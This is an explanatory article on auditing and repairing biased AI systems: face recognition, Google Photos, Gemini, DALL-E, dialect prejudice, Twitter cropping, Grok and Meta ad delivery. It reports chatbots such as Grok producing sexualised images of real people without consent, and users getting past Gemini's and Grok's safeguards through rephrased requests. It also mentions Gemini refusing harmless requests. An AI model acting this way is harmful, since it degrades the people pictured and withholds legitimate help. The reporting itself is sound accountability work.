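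The same page explains why better photography would not solve the problem. Poor lighting can make software miss a true match, especially when the camera underexposes a dark-skinned face, but false positives occur even with excellent portraits. If the software gives pairs of strangers from one group higher similarity scores than pairs from another, a single threshold produces more false matches in the first group. The scores can be higher when the training pictures include too few people from that group.

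NIST still runs these tests. A table it updated in March 2025 divides people into five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, and gives each algorithm's best and worst false match rates and the ratio between them. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reported that differences between groups persisted in the latest results even as the leading companies changed. Overall accuracy has improved a great deal. Slides by NIST's Patrick Grother describe the gains as broad and lasting, but list continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

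Developers submit their own software to NIST, so these are not activist audits. The table also doesn't show which version a particular police force or airport uses.

### The face search used by UK police

Police in the United Kingdom were using an old version of Cognitec's face-matching software. Officers can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office, the interior ministry, reports around 25,000 such searches a month in its *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. It paid the National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's national measurement institute, to test the software for accuracy and fairness.

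The laboratory measured how often a search returned a match for someone who was not in the database. At one of the lower settings, this happened in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The rate was 0.4 percent for Black men and 9.9 percent for Black women. Comparing only racial groups would have missed how heavily the errors fell on women, as Gender Shades had shown for a different task.

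These figures may not reflect everyday use, because the Home Office and the police refused to disclose their current threshold. The Home Office said that, at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99 percent of searches for people in the database. It also said the software was more likely to return wrong matches for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used internal police documents to reconstruct what happened before publication. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a stricter threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following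 month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. At 25,000 searches a month, the number returning a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. Nobody has published how many of the lost matches were correct, so how much this hurt investigations is unknown. The police lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said the council went back to the old threshold to protect the public from people who could cause harm, and that renewed training and guidance would guard against the bias. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of police face recognition in London, answered that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

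Outsiders had little chance to comment. Home Office ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the public report appeared only in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it until the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee local forces, said police seemed to have used the technology without adequate safeguards.

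A technical repair may have been available for some time. The police database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, while the current version was 5.9. Cognitec told Biometric Update that its later upgrades had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). Even if that is correct, the upgrades don't help people whose pictures go through an older version. Gender Shades had tested online services, where a company can replace the software for its customers at once, whereas the Home Office had to install or buy a replacement.

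It chose to buy one from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on Idemia's software reports settings that combine high accuracy with no significant difference between groups. Police can still change the settings as a matter of policy, so the result depends on whether they keep to the ones that passed. By November 2026 the government was calling the new software "without bias", a broader claim than the test supports. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says forces will be able to introduce it from 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the fault. The government also plans to require independent bias tests and create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force using the technology.

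Until then, protection against a false match depends on a trained operator who compares the faces and an investigator who looks for other evidence. Police inspectors found in 2026 that these checks were uneven. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on matches without enough further checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a few cases, officers' reliance on the software led to inappropriate action. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match.

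The inspectors also found users searching with blurred pictures or pictures that showed several faces. Benchmarks made of clear portraits are a poor guide to such searches. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) describes an experiment that degraded computer-generated faces in several ways, including lower resolution and changes of pose. False positives tended to be highest for Black people, especially women, though the differences between groups shrank as the pictures got worse. Differences in missed matches grew, with the highest rates among Asian and Black women. A product's fairness on good photographs therefore may not carry over to poor ones, and whether the differences grow or shrink depends on which error an auditor counts.

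### Whose faces go into the repair

Companies often try to fix such faults by collecting more pictures of the people their software serves badly. The objection to IBM's Diversity in Faces, a collection of Flickr photographs, concerned the people pictured as well as the uploaders. *Saving Face* notes that the photographs carried Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a picture. But whoever posts a picture grants the licence, and the person in it may not know that IBM has it.

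Making face datasets more representative mainly burdens the people whom earlier collections left out, because companies lack images of them. *Saving Face* also describes a start-up's deal with the government of Zimbabwe to gather millions of citizens' faces from street cameras, transport security and a national database. There is no sign that an audit prompted the deal, but it shows that a demand for more varied data can be used to justify collection on this scale. People could get more accurate software this way but lose control over who can identify them.

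Auditors face the same difficulty. The collection behind the *Saving Face* benchmark held 338,896 pictures of white people and 29,613 of Black people. Because the researchers wanted equal groups, each picture of a Black celebrity was more likely to end up in the benchmark than each picture of a white one. They could not practically ask the celebrities for consent, and they acknowledged that being a public figure does not amount to agreeing to be in a test. Computer-generated faces, like those in the experiment on police images, only reduce the problem, since the programs that make them generally learn from photographs of real people.

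### Products that left public testing

Two of the companies in the re-audit became harder to test. In September 2019 IBM removed face recognition from the service it offered to the public. Kairos put its service behind an expensive paywall after the re-audit reported its error rates. *Saving Face* presents both moves as signs that audits had made companies wary. The timing fits that explanation, but the paper doesn't quote either company on why it acted, and a business can change its prices or drop a product for many other reasons.

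Withdrawing a faulty product helps because developers stop building it into new applications. However, large customers may keep using the software after outsiders lose access to it. Of the three companies in Gender Shades, IBM had the widest gap left at the re-audit. After the withdrawal, an auditor with an ordinary account could not find out whether IBM had closed it.

A high price also limits who can carry out an audit. The ACLU could easily afford to test Rekognition on photographs of members of Congress because Amazon sold the service cheaply to anyone who opened an account.

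## When does a repair hide a fault instead of removing it?

Microsoft improved its gender classifier after Gender Shades, while IBM eventually stopped offering face recognition to the public. Either step would remove errors from an auditor's results, but only Microsoft's gave customers a more accurate classifier. Companies can also block a particular answer, or correct a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. A re-audit that only repeats the original test may find no errors after any of these four repairs.

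| Repair | What changes | What a re-audit should test |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A filter stops certain requests or answers | Correct uses of the blocked answer, closely related requests, other products with the same model |
| Surface correction | Software rewrites the request or adjusts the answer | Requests for which the correction would be wrong |
| Retraining | The model itself | New examples of the fault, including some that never name the group |
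| Withdrawal | Customers lose the feature | Other versions of the product that may still offer it |

Outsiders cannot always tell the four apart. For example, a customer can see the same refusal whether the company trained the model to refuse or added a filter. Companies may also block an answer in the first week and retrain the model over the following year.

### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

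In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer, tweeted that the new Google Photos app had labeled pictures of him and a Black friend "Gorillas". CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* reports that a senior Google engineer replied about two hours later. Google stopped applying the label and promised longer-term fixes. Two former Google employees later blamed training data with too few photos of Black people, and said the company had asked too few of its staff to try the app before release.

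Uploading Alciné's pictures again after Google's block would have shown no error. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a more revealing test, a search for actual animals in a collection of 40,000 images. The app found pandas and poodles, and searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" also worked, but it returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked those four words.

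Five years later the block appeared wider. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) describes a search of 44 images in which Google's app recognised most other animals but no gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans. A collection that small could produce a few misses by chance, but Google's spokesman confirmed that the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape. Apple's photo app had much the same gap, although Alciné's complaint was not about Apple.

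The newspaper also tried Google Lens, which searches the web with a picture. When the reporters gave it a photo of a gorilla, it returned photos of other gorillas but no name for the animal. Apparently the software could recognise a gorilla, but Google was withholding the word. The test did not show whether the software would still have confused a Black person with a gorilla. Outsiders could no longer test that in Google Photos and could not confirm any improvement Google had made.

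Blocking the word "gorilla" could not have prevented the similar faults that turned up in two other Google products. A former employee told the newspaper that Google's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, years after the Photos incident, and that Google fixed the problem before customers had access. *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* recounts how the campaign group AlgorithmWatch found in 2020 that a Google image-labelling service had identified a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun.

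Google defended the block by saying that the label's benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who joined the company after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while". Few people need to search for gorillas, and the insult is severe. The app had 500 million users by 2018, so an error that reached one user in a million each year would still insult 500 people annually.

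That is a good case for blocking the label at once, but a less persuasive guide to what Google should have done over the next eight years. By 2023 the company could have published evidence that the confusion was gone, or said openly that no achievable error rate would be low enough to restore the label. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher, asked how people could trust the software in other settings if the problem remained unsolved.

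The 2023 result may no longer describe the app. PetaPixel's *Google Resumes Rollout of AI-Based ‘Ask Photos’ Image Search* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Google resumed releasing a search tool built on its Gemini models. Google said it had combined the tool with the older search so that simple requests would return results faster. A new test would have to try both simple and complex requests, because a block in the older search might not apply to Gemini's answers.

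### Adding diversity to pictures

A company can also leave a model's tendencies in place and correct for them on each request. OpenAI did this with DALL-E 2, a 2022 program that made pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that requests for a lawyer tended to produce white-looking men and requests for a nurse tended to produce women. In July 2022, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, it announced a correction for requests that described a person without specifying race or gender. In the company's internal evaluation, users were twelve times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the correction.

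OpenAI said only that the correction worked "at the system level". Users soon investigated by asking for pictures of a person holding a sign, without saying what the sign should read. Some of the pictures showed signs with words such as "black" or "female", probably because OpenAI's software was adding those words to the request before passing it to the model.

Such a correction is fast, and a company can revise it without training a new model. But it has to apply only where it makes sense. In February 2024 users of Google's Gemini asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and got people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where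 a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not make clear whether Google had altered users' requests, as OpenAI seems to have done, or the model. Google began to allow pictures of people again in August 2024, with a newer model.

An auditor who had asked Gemini for 1,000 pictures of doctors and counted skin colours would probably have been impressed. The fault showed up only in requests about particular periods and places. Even the pictures of doctors would be hard to score because, unlike a face-matching benchmark, they have no agreed right answer. Such pictures could reflect the current mix of doctors, the population of the user's country or the population of the world, which was OpenAI's choice.

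Tests from October 2026 found that image tools' refusals could also depend on how a user phrased the request. After a French member of parliament posted a photo of a Muslim woman altered to remove her hijab, the Guardian asked several chatbots to make the same kind of change to an AI-generated picture. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok complied. Gemini first refused, citing consent, but removed the hijab when asked to make the woman look more "western". Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that the chatbots refused some requests to remove dresses. These few trials do not give failure rates, but they suggest that the companies had guarded against undressing in the usual sense and overlooked a change that the woman pictured might find just as degrading.

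### Training that left dialect prejudice in place

Retraining changes the model itself, but it may fix only the kinds of fault that the trainers can see. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The researchers adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge the same speaker in two dialects without knowing it is one person. They gave language models pairs of tweets with roughly the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English. Without mentioning race, they then asked the models to describe the writer, suggest an occupation or decide a criminal case.

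*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) summarises the results. The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and greater criminality. In the hypothetical trials, where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 percent of those who wrote in Standard American English. In murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 percent of the first group and 22.8 percent of the second.

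OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on human feedback, which means that people rated the model's answers and the company trained it to produce the kind they preferred. When asked directly about Black people, GPT-3.5 described them much more favourably than the earlier GPT-3 did, but its dialect prejudice was no weaker. A likely reason is that raters can recognise an insult in a single answer but can detect dialect prejudice only by comparing answers to two versions of the same text.

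Harvey and colleagues object to the tweets Hofmann's team used. Crowdworkers had translated the originals into Standard American English, and often made them more formal or removed swear words. In more than 10 percent of the pairs, the African American English version contained more swearing, which could by itself have drawn a more negative response. Other checks by Hofmann's team, including tests of individual grammatical features and of other dialects, make it unlikely that swearing explains the whole effect, though it may have made the effect larger.

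To avoid the problem, Harvey and colleagues measured the quality of a chatbot's answers instead of its attitudes towards the writer. They generated matching questions in several dialects and put them to Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. Rufus gave worse answers to questions in minority dialects, and typing errors made the difference larger. The researchers point out that attempts to make models safer may contribute to this, because filters that remove harmful text from training data disproportionately flag writing by and about minorities, which can leave a model with fewer examples of their dialects to learn from.

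The models in Hofmann's study are several generations old. In the résumé tests by Gao, Jiang and Yan, newer models no longer favoured white-sounding names, though names are a fairly obvious cue. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for less obvious bias in GPT-5.4. The researchers had the model play people of different races, genders and political views, with 20 characters per group, and choose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations. In one, a parent could give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. The researchers measured the difference between the groups most and least likely to choose an action.

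They found 506 scenarios with a statistically significant difference, covering all 17 areas of daily life they examined. Some patterns recurred. Across 20 scenarios, for instance, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels such as apps and forms 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for white, Black and Asian characters.

The number 506 does not show how common such bias is, because the researchers were looking for it. They started with 804 combinations of an activity and a characteristic such as race. When a scenario showed no significant difference, they could generate another up to three times. Suppose GPT-5.4 had treated all groups alike. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate and four independent attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm per combination would be

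1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.19,

or about 150 of the 804. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the 506. A harder question is how far the results apply to an agent working for a real customer, since playing a Native American character is a different task from booking childcare for a Native American parent.

The second half of the study suggests why human raters might miss this kind of bias. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 people which cases most deserved review. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women seem too fearful, while another found it realistic. If raters share a stereotype, training on their preferences is unlikely to remove it. Neither this study nor the Rufus audit repeated Hofmann's test on a 2026 model, so neither shows how much of the original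 dialect prejudice remains.

### Twitter stops cropping

Twitter dealt with a biased model by no longer using it to decide how to crop pictures. The site used to crop large pictures automatically to fit its previews. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) recounts how a white researcher named Madland posted a screenshot in 2020 of himself and a Black colleague, whose face Zoom's software had failed to recognise. Twitter's preview showed only Madland. Other users posted their own test pictures and debated whether there was a pattern. Twitter replied that it had tested the software for bias before introducing it.

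The company then measured the problem more thoroughly. For *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), three of its researchers, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, placed portraits of different people in the same picture and recorded which one the software favoured. Without bias, each person would have had a 50 percent chance of being favoured. The software departed from this by 4 percentage points in favour of white people over Black people, and by 8 points in favour of women over men. The racial difference was larger among women (7 points) than among men (2 points).

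These averages are modest, but the software's cropping method magnified them. It scored each point in a picture by how likely it was to attract a viewer's eye, then centred the preview on the highest-scoring point. If one face scored 0.51 and another 0.50, the first could fill the preview and the second could disappear. Retraining might have spread these exclusions more evenly between groups, but the software would still have determined who was left out. The researchers recommended letting users decide instead, and by May 2021 Twitter was showing most pictures whole in its phone apps.

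In August 2021 Twitter released the cropping code and commissioned an audit of it through a "bias bounty", a contest with prizes for finding further harms. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces and found that the model gave higher scores to faces that looked slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. Another entry found that it favored Latin script over Arabic. Retraining aimed only at the original complaint could easily have missed these faults. By then the findings had little consequence for Twitter, because it had already stopped using the software for most pictures. After Elon Musk took over Twitter in 2022, the company disbanded the ethics team that had run the contest.

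### Grok's sexualised images

A much more serious dispute over pictures arose after Twitter had become X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's parent company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or without clothes, and Grok's public account posted the results. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

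Several outside groups estimated how many were sexual:

- AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, examined over 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53 percent of them, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).
- Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour during one day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).
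- Conger and colleagues used AI models to examine 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand and estimated that at least 41 percent of all posts, or 1.8 million, sexualised women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classified 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. That is 65 percent, or about 3 million images in all.

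The last two estimates differ partly because the CCDH included men and children. It also counted anyone in swimwear or underwear. As Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes, the group did not look at users' requests, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of invented people.

The CCDH also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes these as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the CCDH extrapolated this figure from 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the classification of the images adds more uncertainty.

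On 8 January, X began limiting Grok's image creation on X to paying users. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that non-subscribers could still make images in the separate Grok app. The following week, X said it would stop Grok's public account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing and add further limits in places where such content is illegal. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

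Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test of the chatbot itself. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 percent) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67 percent) on 27 and 28 January, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. With so few requests, the fall could be due to chance, and the companies did not answer questions about whether they had changed anything in between.

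X had promised to block such images in public posts, and Reuters found that the flood there had stopped. This helped the women concerned, since public posting had been a large part of the harm. But a person can still make an image in a private chat and post it elsewhere. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, so a broader block was feasible. When Reuters asked about the results, xAI repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

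Other checks found gaps. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports a think tank's finding that most of the user-made Grok content it analysed in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on Grok's platform. Those images could predate the restrictions, but WIRED also found users getting round the restrictions with indirect descriptions, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). The same article reports preliminary findings from Canada's privacy commissioner, who had yet to see evidence that the new safeguards worked.

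Regulators have since begun their own tests. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, planned to test Grok on X in February and March 2026 using accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). In October, Ofcom narrowed its ongoing investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. The European Commission opened an investigation in January, and Vergnolle was still awaiting its outcome in December. European law already required X to assess the risks of its service each year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three published reports had assessed Grok.

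## Did the change to Meta's advertising system give people more access to housing and jobs?

Google and Twitter chose how far to repair their products. Meta had less freedom when it changed the delivery of housing ads in January 2023, because its settlement of a US government lawsuit required it to meet numerical targets under court supervision. Researchers who tested the new system in 2025 found that it made the audience for an ad more balanced by race, but that the same money reached fewer people. They did not measure who went on to rent a flat or get a job.

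### From targeting to delivery

In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Facebook, as Meta was then called, let advertisers exclude users by race. In 2018 it reported that the site let employers limit job ads to men. Both articles were about targeting, an advertiser's choice of who may see an ad.

Even if the advertiser excludes nobody, the platform's software decides which eligible users see the ad, in a second stage called delivery. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues developed a way to test delivery with paired ads in 2019. The logic resembles that of paired housing tests. If the advertiser treats two ads alike but they reach different groups, the platform's algorithm is the likely cause. Ali's team found that delivery skewed audiences by gender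 and race. Later audits used the same approach on job ads (2021) and education ads (2024), and found skews that may break anti-discrimination law.

In March 2019, Facebook settled a lawsuit brought by the National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs. This first settlement dealt mainly with targeting. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), from December 2019 Facebook stopped offering housing advertisers any targeting option that described a legally protected group or appeared to be associated with one. It put active housing ads in a public library, where people could find ads that Facebook had not shown them. It also modified a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and renamed it Special Ad Audience.

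The modified tool did little to fix the bias. In an audit published in 2022, Sapiezynski and colleagues found demographic bias in both the old version and the new one. Removing race or sex from a tool leaves in other traits that correlate with them, such as where people live.

HUD, the federal housing department, filed its own complaint in August 2018 and charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019. According to the settlement, the complaint covered ad delivery as well as targeting. Ali's experiments were published after the complaint was filed, so that audit cannot have started the case, though it did supply public evidence on delivery. Facebook was also facing criticism from the civil rights audit it had commissioned.

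The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and filed the settlement the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the department's web page on the case. That sum is small for a company of Meta's size, and the possibility of continued litigation was a stronger threat. The settlement would lapse if the two sides failed to agree on targets for a new ad delivery system. Damian Williams, the federal prosecutor in New York, said in the department's announcement that his office would continue the lawsuit if Meta did not change its system enough. The two sides agreed on targets in January 2023.

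### How the system changes an auction

When Meta has a chance to show a user an ad, the ads aimed at that user compete in an auction. They compete on their total value:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers usually set only a budget and let Meta choose the bid for each user.

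Suppose a landlord's ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.1. Meta predicts a 3 percent chance that Ben will click and a 2 percent chance that Anna will, perhaps because men clicked more often on similar ads. The ad's total value is 10 × 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.4 for Ben and 0.3 for Anna. If a shoe ad has a value of 0.35 for both of them, Ben sees the landlord's ad and Anna sees the shoe ad, even though the landlord didn't ask Meta to treat them differently.

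Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) periodically checks who has seen a housing ad and multiplies the bid to correct any imbalance. It could raise the bid for Anna by half, which brings the ad's value for her to 0.4, so that both she and Ben see the ad. Or it could cut the bid for Ben by a fifth, which brings the value for him to 0.34, so that neither sees it. Either step closes the gap between them, but only the first gives anyone more access to housing. The second is levelling down, which means making groups equal by giving the better-served group less without giving the other group more.

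VRS adjusts how Meta's predictions of who will click affect the auction, but leaves the predictions themselves unchanged. The software that changes the bids receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the imbalance, but not the user's race or sex. It then predicts whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the imbalance. To measure the imbalance, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

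### What counts as a balanced audience

The settlement compares the people who saw an ad with the people who could have seen it. It counts impressions, meaning single showings of an ad, and uses two ratios for each group:

eligible ratio = impressions of all ads on Meta that went to the group ÷ impressions of all ads on Meta that went to the whole eligible audience, both over the past 30 days;

delivery ratio = impressions of this ad that went to the group ÷ all impressions of this ad.

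The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind in those 30 days. From the two ratios Meta calculates

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

If men received 0.4 of an ad's impressions and women 0.6, while the eligible ratio was 0.5 for each, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 percent. Unlike the statistical measure of the same name, this variance is roughly the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the eligible ratios. In this example, a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men.

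The eligible ratio depends on how much people use Meta's apps. If an eligible audience had equal numbers of men and women, but the women had seen three times as many ads over the month, the ratio would be 0.25 for men and 0.75 for women. An ad that went to men a quarter of the time would then get a perfect score of zero. Meta can defend this, because it has fewer chances to show an ad to people who seldom log in. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for lawyers and enforcement agencies that draws on the work by Imana's team, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that the goal should not depend on past ad delivery at all.

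The formula also takes the advertiser's targeting as given. If white users account for 90 percent of the impressions received by a landlord's eligible audience, VRS aims for 90 percent white delivery. Limits on targeting therefore still matter. Meta announced that from March 2025 housing, job and finance advertisers could no longer use certain uploaded customer lists to choose their audiences in the United States. It later dropped the plan, stating in *Version 22.0*, a notice to software developers, that the rollout "will not proceed".

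Another weakness is that Meta calculates variance for race and sex separately. Suppose the eligible audience has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. An ad shown only to equal numbers of white women and Black men would have zero variance on both measures, although no Black woman saw it. Ebadolahi points out that the system does not protect against such combined discrimination, or against discrimination on grounds such as disability and national origin. The government's lawsuit had alleged discrimination on both of those grounds.

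Meta had to bring only a certain share of ads under the limit. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the targets in a letter to the court, and they rose in three steps during 2023. By the end of April, 82.6 percent of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a variance for sex of 10 percent or less. By the end of December, the target was 91.7 percent. The targets for estimated race rose from 72.2 to 81 percent. The letter does not give the share of ads that met these limits before Meta introduced the system, so the targets alone do not show how much Meta had to improve.

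### Thirty-six pairs of ads

In 2025, Imana and colleagues compared the same ads with and without VRS, using only an ordinary advertiser's account. Meta appears to switch VRS on when an advertiser declares that an ad is about housing, so the researchers declared one ad in each pair as housing and left the other undeclared. They used ads for a hair product, golf, insurance, a financial product and two education programmes, because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads and may reject undeclared ones. They chose ads they expected to reach an unbalanced audience without VRS.

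They tested each of the six ads for race and for sex on three audiences, which made 36 pairs. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, so the 72 ads cost at most $1,440. The audiences came from North Carolina's public voter records, with 7,500 people in each of four groups: Black men, Black women, white men and white women.

Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers uploaded only Black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from the others. They then used Meta's figures on where it had shown the ad to work out the racial split. This method has a weakness, because race and place change together. Earlier audits had run every test a second time with the areas swapped and got similar results, so Imana's team skipped the second run to save money.

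VRS reduced variance by race from above 10 percent to below 10 percent in all 18 tests, and to below 5 percent in 15 of them. Variance by sex had less room to fall, because it was already under 5 percent in 15 of the 18 tests without VRS.

These figures are partly circular. Only Meta can calculate the true eligible ratio, so the researchers estimated it as the average delivery ratio of the ads that ran with VRS, and those ads were bound to lie close to their own average. However, a separate check supports the estimate. The researchers had uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters, but Meta did not find accounts for all of them. By Meta's figures, about 43 percent of the people it found were Black, which is close to the estimated eligible ratio of 42 percent. The system therefore seems to have steered the ads towards the audience that was available.

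In achieving this balance, VRS reduced reach, the number of different people who saw an ad, by 9.82 percent on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02 percent. Because every ad had the same budget, these figures largely measure the same effect. The two ads in each pair went to different audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other. Competition from other advertisers could therefore have affected a single pair, but it is a less likely explanation for a pattern across all 36.

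Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the six pairs that used the hair ad. In four of them, including all three tests for sex, both groups saw less of the ad with VRS than without it. In a fifth, one group saw much less of the ad and the other did not gain correspondingly. But the hair ad is an odd stand-in for a housing ad. Without VRS it went mostly to Black users, so balancing it meant showing it to fewer of them. A housing ad that had mostly reached white users would have shifted toward Black users instead.

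How much a 10 percent loss of reach matters depends on what the ad offers. If 900 people see an ad for one flat instead of 1,000, fewer people have a chance at it, but one tenant still gets it, and a more balanced audience may change who that is. For a lender or training scheme that can accept everyone who qualifies, lower reach could mean that fewer people benefit. The advertiser could spend more to make up for the lost reach, but would first have to notice it, and Meta does not report how VRS affects an ad's costs.

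The researchers also tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among four campaigns, one for each combination of race and sex. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons with a single campaign under VRS, the divided budget reached more people in each group. The method does not guarantee equal impressions, and dividing a budget becomes awkward with many groups. Most advertisers also do not know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to divide the money for them, using the estimates it already makes for VRS. Still, the result suggests that the loss of reach came from Meta's design and that fairness does not require it.

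### How Meta could meet its targets without widening access

Nothing in the settlement obliged Meta to avoid that loss. Imana and colleagues found three gaps in its terms.

The targets count impressions instead of people. If a housing ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each receive half of the impressions. If they also each make up half of the eligible audience, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women have seen the ad. The researchers recommend calculating variance from reach, the number of people who see an ad.

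Another gap is that every ad above the minimum size counts equally, whether it had 1,000 impressions or a million. Since only 81 percent of ads had to meet the 10 percent limit for race, Meta could in theory miss it on the largest 19 percent. To estimate the possible effect, Imana's team examined nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024, a category for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. The largest 19 percent received 78.9 percent of all impressions, while a random 19 percent would have received about 19 percent. Housing ads may not follow the same pattern, though the researchers consider the assumption that they do consistent with other data from Meta.

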